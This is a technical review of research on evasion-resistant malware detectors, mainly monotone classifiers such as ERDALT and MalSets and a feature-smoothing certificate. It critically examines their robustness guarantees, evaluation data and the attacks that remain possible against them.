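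No program evaded the ordinary network, but with only 200 programs tested, that result is consistent with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%. Each attack also had only a minute, and an attacker who knew the network could search for feature increases that lower its score for a program, whereas no increase can lower the monotone network's score.

### ERDALT against simpler defences

Gimenez and colleagues compared ERDALT with two other defences that used EMBER's features. One was adversarial training, and the other discarded every feature that decreased in any known perturbation vector, then trained a classifier on the rest. All the defences had access to the same number of attacked samples.

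| Defence | Classifier | AUC | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

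These figures give little reason to prefer ERDALT. A random forest with feature selection did better on both measures, and adversarial training gave a much higher AUC with about the same robustness. A difference of one percentage point in the robustness rate is only two programs out of 200.

ERDALT used more of EMBER's information than feature selection did. Feature selection rejected most of the features based on bytes and strings, while ERDALT kept many of them in combinations. But these combinations only had to withstand the attacks in the training examples, and no useful combination of byte shares alone withstands every addition.

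Removing parts of ERDALT showed what each contributed:

| Linear layer | Monotone network | AUC | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The linear layer improved detection and robustness, even without the monotone network. Gimenez and colleagues attribute this to feature selection, since the layer can ignore features that attackers can easily lower. Making the network monotone reduced robustness when the layer was absent. With the layer, it improved robustness by another five points and slightly lowered AUC. This fits the theory that both the layer and the network have to be monotone.

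All these defences were probably tested on attacks they had already learned from. Gimenez and colleagues name only one source of attacks, the software package secml-malware, by Demetrio and colleagues, and give no separate source for the 1,033 training samples. If those samples came from the same package, feature selection had already removed the features that its attacks were known to lower, and a perfect score is much less surprising.

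The attacks in Demetrio et al. (2020) insert unexecuted content from benign programs at the end of the file or in new sections. A detector that withstands them may still fail against an attacker who hides imports or rewrites code. Training on seven of the eight attacks and testing on the eighth would at least show whether the learned features protect against unfamiliar changes.

### A certificate from removing groups of features

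In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) present a certificate that limits the size of a change, whereas the monotone proof limits its direction. They divide EMBER's 2,381 features into groups of about 50 related features, then create 50 altered copies of each file's feature list. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add random noise to 10% of the remaining features. A classifier trained on similarly altered copies labels each one, and the file receives the majority label.

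The certificate is a distance R within which no change to the features should alter the verdict:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In Giri and colleagues' example, 90 of 100 copies receive a malicious verdict and p is about 0.78. With σ = 0.3, R is about 0.23. The certificate then covers every feature list x′ for which

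√(Σ (x′_i − x_i)²) < 0.23

In contrast to the monotone guarantee, this includes decreases as well as increases, but only very small ones. Giri and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features. If the features keep their original scale, the certificate covers these changes:

| Change | Distance | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| One byte value's share falls by 0.10 and another's rises by 0.10 | 0.14 | Yes, if nothing else changes |
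| A count rises by 1 | 1 | No |
| The file grows by one byte | At least 1 | No |

On that scale, an attacker could leave the certified region by adding one byte to the file. Even a unanimous vote would hardly help, because R can't exceed about 0.3 with 50 copies and the same noise.

The formula is also a problem because it comes from work on images by Cohen and colleagues, who add noise to every input value. Giri and colleagues add noise to only about 8% of the features in each copy. Suppose a classifier reports malware whenever one particular feature is below 0.50, and the file's value is 0.49. About 48 of the 50 copies receive a malicious verdict, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. If the attacker raises the feature to 0.51, most copies no longer do, so the verdict changes after a move of 0.02. A trained detector would use many features and might be more stable, but the formula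 doesn't prove that it is.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. Giri and colleagues altered malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. The undefended detector caught 99.80% of the altered files, and the defended one caught 99.86%. A clear difference appeared only when they also added random noise and removed groups of features, much as they had done during training. With 10% of the groups affected, the undefended detector caught 94.77% and the defended one still caught 99.86%. Huang and colleagues' tests with API calls showed that random changes are a weak substitute for an attack.

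## Android features pooled by their maximum

Monotone detectors withstand added content, but the older ones performed much worse than ordinary detectors on unaltered files. *More Is Never Less*, by Herzog and colleagues, presents MalSets, a monotone Android detector designed to narrow that gap. MalSets turns every string extracted from an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position across all the lists. On unaltered apps, its F1 score was 38.4%, compared with 23.9% for the best older monotone detector in the same test. MalSets without the monotone restriction scored 48.1%, about ten points higher than with it.

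### The sum in a network's first layer

The first layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies the feature list x by a table of learned numbers, W, with one column for each feature. When every feature is 0 or 1, the result includes a column once if the app has that feature and leaves it out otherwise:

W x = Σ w_s over all features s present in the app

Here w_s is the column for feature s. The layer therefore adds one vector per feature, much as DREBIN's linear classifier adds one weight per feature. Herzog and colleagues confirmed this with DeepDrebin, a network of the kind Grosse and colleagues had attacked. They rewrote trained copies of it as explicit sums of vectors, and the results were exactly the same.

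Added benign features can defeat such a sum by cancelling malicious evidence, if their vectors are negative where the malware's are positive. They can also outweigh that evidence by raising values that push the later layers towards a benign classification. Both happened to DeepDrebin under a white-box attack. The active share of neurons that usually indicate malware fell from 28% to 13%, while the active share of those that usually indicate a benign app rose from 18% to 29%.

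A sum is not fragile in itself, however. As Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved, any function of a set can take the form

ρ( Σ φ(s) over all elements s of the set )

provided that the possible elements are countable, as strings are. φ turns each element into a vector, and ρ turns the total into an answer. This form covers robust detectors as well as fragile ones, so the weakness comes from the particular φ and ρ that a detector learns.

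### Taking the maximum instead

Zaheer and colleagues also tried a maximum in place of the sum in one type of layer, and it worked better in some applications. *Representation Learning with Multisets* (2019) links this variant to a 2017 design by Qi and colleagues. MalSets uses the maximum as follows:

1. A text encoder, a ready-made model that converts text to numbers, turns each string s into a vector e(s) of 3,072 numbers.
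2. A small network φ reduces each vector to 200 values, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest value among the app's strings.
4. The final layer multiplies the 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up.

For an app with the set of strings S, the score is

f(S) = b + Σ w_j · r_j(S), where r_j(S) = max φ_j(e(s)) over all s in S

The sum runs over the 200 positions j, and b is a constant. Training adjusts φ, b and the weights w_j but leaves the encoder unchanged. Each weight is ln(1 + e^θ), which is positive for any value of the trained parameter θ.

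If an attacker adds a set of strings o, then for every position j

r_j(S ∪ o) = max( r_j(S), r_j(o) ) ≥ r_j(S)

f(S ∪ o) − f(S) = Σ w_j · ( r_j(S ∪ o) − r_j(S) ) ≥ 0

The score can't fall, no matter how many strings the attacker adds or how much the attacker knows about the detector.

An invented example with two positions shows why the weights matter as well as the maximum. Suppose a malicious app has two strings with the vectors (2.0, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.1), and the attacker adds three benign strings that each have the vector (−1.0, 0.5). The sum changes from (3.0, 0.3) to (0.0, 1.8), while the maximum changes only from (2.0, 0.2) to (2.0, 0.5). With a detection threshold of 1.60, the scores are:

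| Pooling | Weights | Original malware | After the additions | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 and −1 | 2.70 | −1.80 | Benign |
| Sum | 1 and 0.5 | 3.15 | 0.90 | Benign |
| Maximum | 1 and −1 | 1.80 | 1.50 | Benign |
| Maximum | 1 and 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.25 | Malware |

Non-negative weights are not enough if the features are summed, because the benign strings cancel the malicious value in the first position. Taking the maximum preserves that value, but the attacker can still lower the score if the second position has a negative weight.

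The negative values in this example could not occur in MalSets, because φ never produces them. MalSets would have the same guarantee with a sum, since a sum of non-negative values can't fall when strings are added. The reason to use the maximum instead is that it detects malware better.

### Strings that appear after training

Most detectors built on DREBIN's features use a list of strings chosen during training and ignore all others. In the data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. A text encoder can produce a vector for any string, and similar strings tend to get similar vectors. A newly seen web address can therefore count as evidence if it resembles addresses from the training data.

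The 85% figure overstates the problem for a typical app. The comparison detectors used a list of 10,000 strings, which covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period. Most of the loss therefore came from limiting the list to 10,000 strings, and new strings added little.

### The Hypercube dataset

The test data came from Hypercube, a dataset that Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025). They had found that the way apps were collected could greatly change a detector's results. In one experiment, they trained five detectors on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. The F1 scores were between 81% and 94% when the test apps came from the same sources, but fell below 9% when the researchers swapped the sources of the benign apps and the malware. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise which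 market an app came from. More than half of the 42 Android datasets the researchers surveyed mixed sources in some way.

Hypercube therefore takes all its apps from Google Play. It orders them by upload date, because attackers can easily change the date stored in an app's code. An app counts as malicious if at least two antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it. A stricter rule would leave out malware that is harder to recognise. In AndroZoo, the large app archive that the dataset draws on, requiring four engines would exclude more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags. Hypercube has about nine benign apps for each malicious one.

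Detectors do much worse under these conditions than in most earlier studies. Five existing detectors, including DREBIN and DeepDrebin, had average F1 scores of 27% to 46%. On a version of the data in which 42% of the apps were malicious, the same detectors scored 55% to 61%. The realistic ratio of one malicious app in ten is based on a 2019 estimate, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge may be out of date. They designed the dataset to study how apps change over time and did not use it to test any attacks.

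Herzog and colleagues used an extended release with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021 and updated it every month from January 2022. An average of about 4,700 apps arrived each month, and the detector received the correct labels for the 400 it was least certain about, as if an analyst had examined them. They used the first six months to choose the detectors' settings and reported results for the following 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024.

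### The cost on unaltered apps

The table compares four designs with and without the monotone restriction. The first three use the list of 10,000 strings. The monotone boosted trees are adapted from the Windows detector by Incer and colleagues.

| Design | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detector (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
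| Maximum over all strings (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% |

MalSets far outperformed the older monotone detectors. Herzog and colleagues also report that the restriction reduced its F1 score by the smallest proportion, 20.2% compared with 22.8% for the linear detector. In percentage points, however, the linear detector lost less, 6.9 compared with 9.7 for MalSets.

The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance needs qualifying. MalSets's F1 score of 38.4% was higher than those of ten of the twelve existing detectors, but three of the ten were within 0.3 points of it. DRMD, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, scored 43.6%. All these scores are low. If missed malware and false alarms were equal in number, then among 10,000 apps, 1,000 of them malicious, MalSets would have caught 384 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 616 benign ones.

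The guarantee also seems to lower the F1 score more as time passes. In the first half of 2022, MalSets had an F1 score of 76.9% and the unrestricted version 79.3%, a difference of 2.4 points. Over the next 30 months, the difference averaged 9.7 points. The early scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the settings on those months, but this applies to both versions. MalSets still went out of date, even though it accepts strings that weren't in its training data.

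Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a monotone detector can't catch a malicious app without also flagging every benign app that contains all of its strings. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of the malware when the detector used 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings. Using more strings makes it possible in principle to separate more of the malware from benign apps, but the detector still has to learn which of the extra strings matter.

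### Which changes helped

The researchers turned DeepDrebin into MalSets one step at a time and tested each version. They also tested a monotone version with a longer fixed list. APG, also called PK-Greedy, is the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues.

| Strings | Source of each string's vector | Pooling | Final weights | F1, unaltered apps | APG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | DeepDrebin's first layer | Sum | Unrestricted | 37.5% | 100% |
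| 10,000 | Learned separately | Sum | Unrestricted | 40.9% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Learned separately | Maximum | Unrestricted | 45.7% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | Text encoder | Maximum | Unrestricted | 42.9% | 97.1% |
| All | Text encoder | Maximum | Unrestricted | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| All | Text encoder | Sum | Unrestricted | 37.8% | 100% |
| 10,000 | Learned separately | Maximum | Non-negative | 36.9% | 0% |
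| 100,000 | Learned separately | Maximum | Non-negative | 40.5% | 0% |
| All | Text encoder | Sum | Non-negative | 36.3% | 0% |
| All | Text encoder | Maximum | Non-negative (MalSets) | 38.4% | 0% |

Pooling by the maximum improved detection in every direct comparison, by 4.8 points with 10,000 strings, 10.3 with all strings and 2.1 in the monotone version. It did almost nothing to stop APG unless the final weights were also non-negative. When the researchers made only the weights in DeepDrebin's output layer non-negative, APG still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

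The evidence for using all strings is weaker. A monotone detector with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text encoder had an F1 score of 40.5%, about two points higher than MalSets. MalSets was better at flagging its own doubtful verdicts, which matters when analysts can check only 400 apps a month. A longer list also raised the F1 score of the monotone boosted trees from 23.9% to 28.2%, which reduces MalSets' lead over them from 14.5 points to about 10.

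Training methods may explain some of the remaining lead. In the versions with separately learned vectors or a text encoder, the final layer is linear. If such a version uses a sum, the whole detector is linear too:

b + Σ_j w_j · Σ_s φ_j(s) = b + Σ_s c_s, where c_s = Σ_j w_j · φ_j(s)

Each string s has its own weight c_s, so the detector in the second row of the table is a linear detector over 10,000 binary features, as is the version of DREBIN in the same test. Yet it scored 40.9% and DREBIN scored 30.5%. Since both can represent the same rules, the ten-point gap must come from how they learned their weights.

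The researchers trained their own detectors differently from the older ones, giving malware extra weight, using a different optimiser and basing each monthly update only on the 400 newest labels. When MalSets was trained with DeepDrebin's optimiser and loss function, the F1 score of MalSets in the first half of 2022 fell from 76.9% to 65.8%. A fair comparison would require training the older monotone detectors with the newer methods as well.

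### The age of the text encoder

The main experiments use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as the encoder. OpenAI released it in January 2024 (*New embedding models and API updates*), so nobody could have run this version of MalSets during the first 18 of the 30 test months. A newer encoder could also have an unfair advantage if it had learned from text that mentioned the test apps. This seems unlikely because the model lacks knowledge of events after September 2021, according to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*.

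Herzog and colleagues also tried three encoders that are older than the dataset. At their best settings, these gave F1 scores between 48.1% and 49.1%, at least as good as OpenAI's model. The highest score came from hashed character sequences, which involve no language model. The benefit may therefore come from the characters that similar strings share rather than from their meaning. Scores also depended on the settings. Sentence-BERT, one of the three, scored 48.1% with vectors of 128 numbers but 37.9% with its full 768.

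These comparisons used the unrestricted version of the detector. The guarantee holds with any encoder that treats each string separately, but the clean performance of MalSets with an older encoder is unknown.

### Five attacks that add code

All five attacks added code fragments from benign apps, up to 100 per malicious app. They differed mainly in what the attacker knew:

- Blind Random knew nothing about the features and picked fragments at random.
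- Informed Random knew the features and picked only fragments that would change them.
- EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero knew the features and could also see the detector's score.
- APG had full knowledge of the detector.

The success rates below are averages over the test months and include only malware that the detector caught before the attack. The five monotone detectors are MalSets, a version of MalSets with 10,000 strings, and the monotone forms of DREBIN, DeepDrebin and boosted trees.

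| Detector | Blind Random | Informed Random | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 66.8% | 97.0% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 68.5% | 99.6% | 100% | 72.9% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 49.5% | 76.8% | 99.4% | 30.2% | 100% |
| RAMDA | 12.2% | 15.3% | 36.5% | 15.3% | 64.4% |
| Unrestricted MalSets | 46.9% | 54.1% | 71.0% | 31.7% | 96.5% |
| Five monotone detectors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

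An attacker who knew nothing about DREBIN's features could get two thirds of the malware past it by adding enough random benign code. EvadeDroid succeeded every time. In the experiments with clusters, where it had only ten queries per app, it had failed on about a quarter of the apps, so the size of the attacker's budget matters.

RAMDA was the most robust of the unrestricted detectors. In this test it used the common list of 10,000 strings instead of its own 379 features, so its robustness here can't be explained by a short feature list. RAMDA combines an ordinary classifier with a second check that flags apps unlike those it has learned to reconstruct. This check may have caught some of the altered malware.

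Herzog and colleagues calculated the effects of each attack from a stored record of the features that 33,280 code fragments add, without building the altered apps. All the attacks except Blind Random followed limits meant to keep the apps realistic, but an app with 100 transplanted fragments might still look suspicious or fail to run. The high success rates against the other detectors may therefore overstate the practical danger. The monotone detectors' result doesn't depend on how realistic the attacks were, because the proof covers every possible addition.

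For the same reason, the zeros in the last row add little to what the proof had already established, though an evasion would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the software. The experiment adds measurements of how much the guarantee reduces detection and how badly other detectors perform without it.

### Retraining on attacked apps

In practice, some altered malware would reach the analysts, and an ordinary detector could learn from it. The researchers therefore also tested the detectors after using APG to alter every malicious app from January 2022 onwards and including the altered apps in the monthly updates. In a harder version, the attacker kept adding fragments until the detector confidently classified the app as benign, which made the app unlikely to be among the 400 sent for labelling. The table gives F1 scores.

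| Detector | No attack | APG, no attacked apps in updates | APG, attacked apps in updates | Same, attacker avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 0% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 0% | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| Unrestricted MalSets | 48.1% | 2.3% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

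MalSets had the highest score under every form of attack. But when the attacker stopped as soon as an app passed as benign, the unrestricted version scored within 1.7 points of MalSets, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. An operator who can label attacked apps every month and expects attackers to stop at that point would lose little by choosing the unrestricted version, and would detect considerably more malware when there was no attack. Against an attacker who avoided labelling, MalSets was eight points ahead.

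If the updates contain no attacked apps, the choice between MalSets and the unrestricted version depends on how much malware is disguised. If the unrestricted version produces as many misses as false alarms, its F1 score would fall below that of MalSets once attackers used APG on about a quarter of the malware.

The identical scores for MalSets suggest that APG left the apps unchanged, since no addition could lower an app's score. Adding code could only make the malware easier to detect. However, this guarantee applies to each month's detector separately. A monthly update can change the weights, so malware that MalSets caught in June may pass unaltered in July.

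### Removing, renaming and hiding strings

The proof assumes that the attack leaves every string in the original app in place. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their tests, though they accept that both are feasible. DroidBreaker, for instance, hides calls from static analysis. In the invented example, hiding the string with the vector (2.0, 0.2) would lower the monotone detector's score from 2.10 to 1.05, and the malware would evade detection.

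Removing benign features may lower the MalSets score, although Herzog and colleagues write that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to such removal. Monotonicity guarantees only that removing a string never raises the score. Removal is harmless only if the string doesn't supply the maximum in any position, or if another string has the same value there. Even a string that is common in benign apps may supply one of the 200 maxima.

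Renaming is probably easier for an attacker than hiding calls. DREBIN's strings include network addresses and the names of an app's components, and whoever writes the malware chooses both. A new name removes one string and adds another, so the proof doesn't apply. The text encoder may give similar names similar vectors, but the attacker can choose a completely different one. Incer and colleagues left such features out of their Windows detector. MalSets uses all of DREBIN's strings, and its tests don't show how many detections depend on names that an attacker could change.
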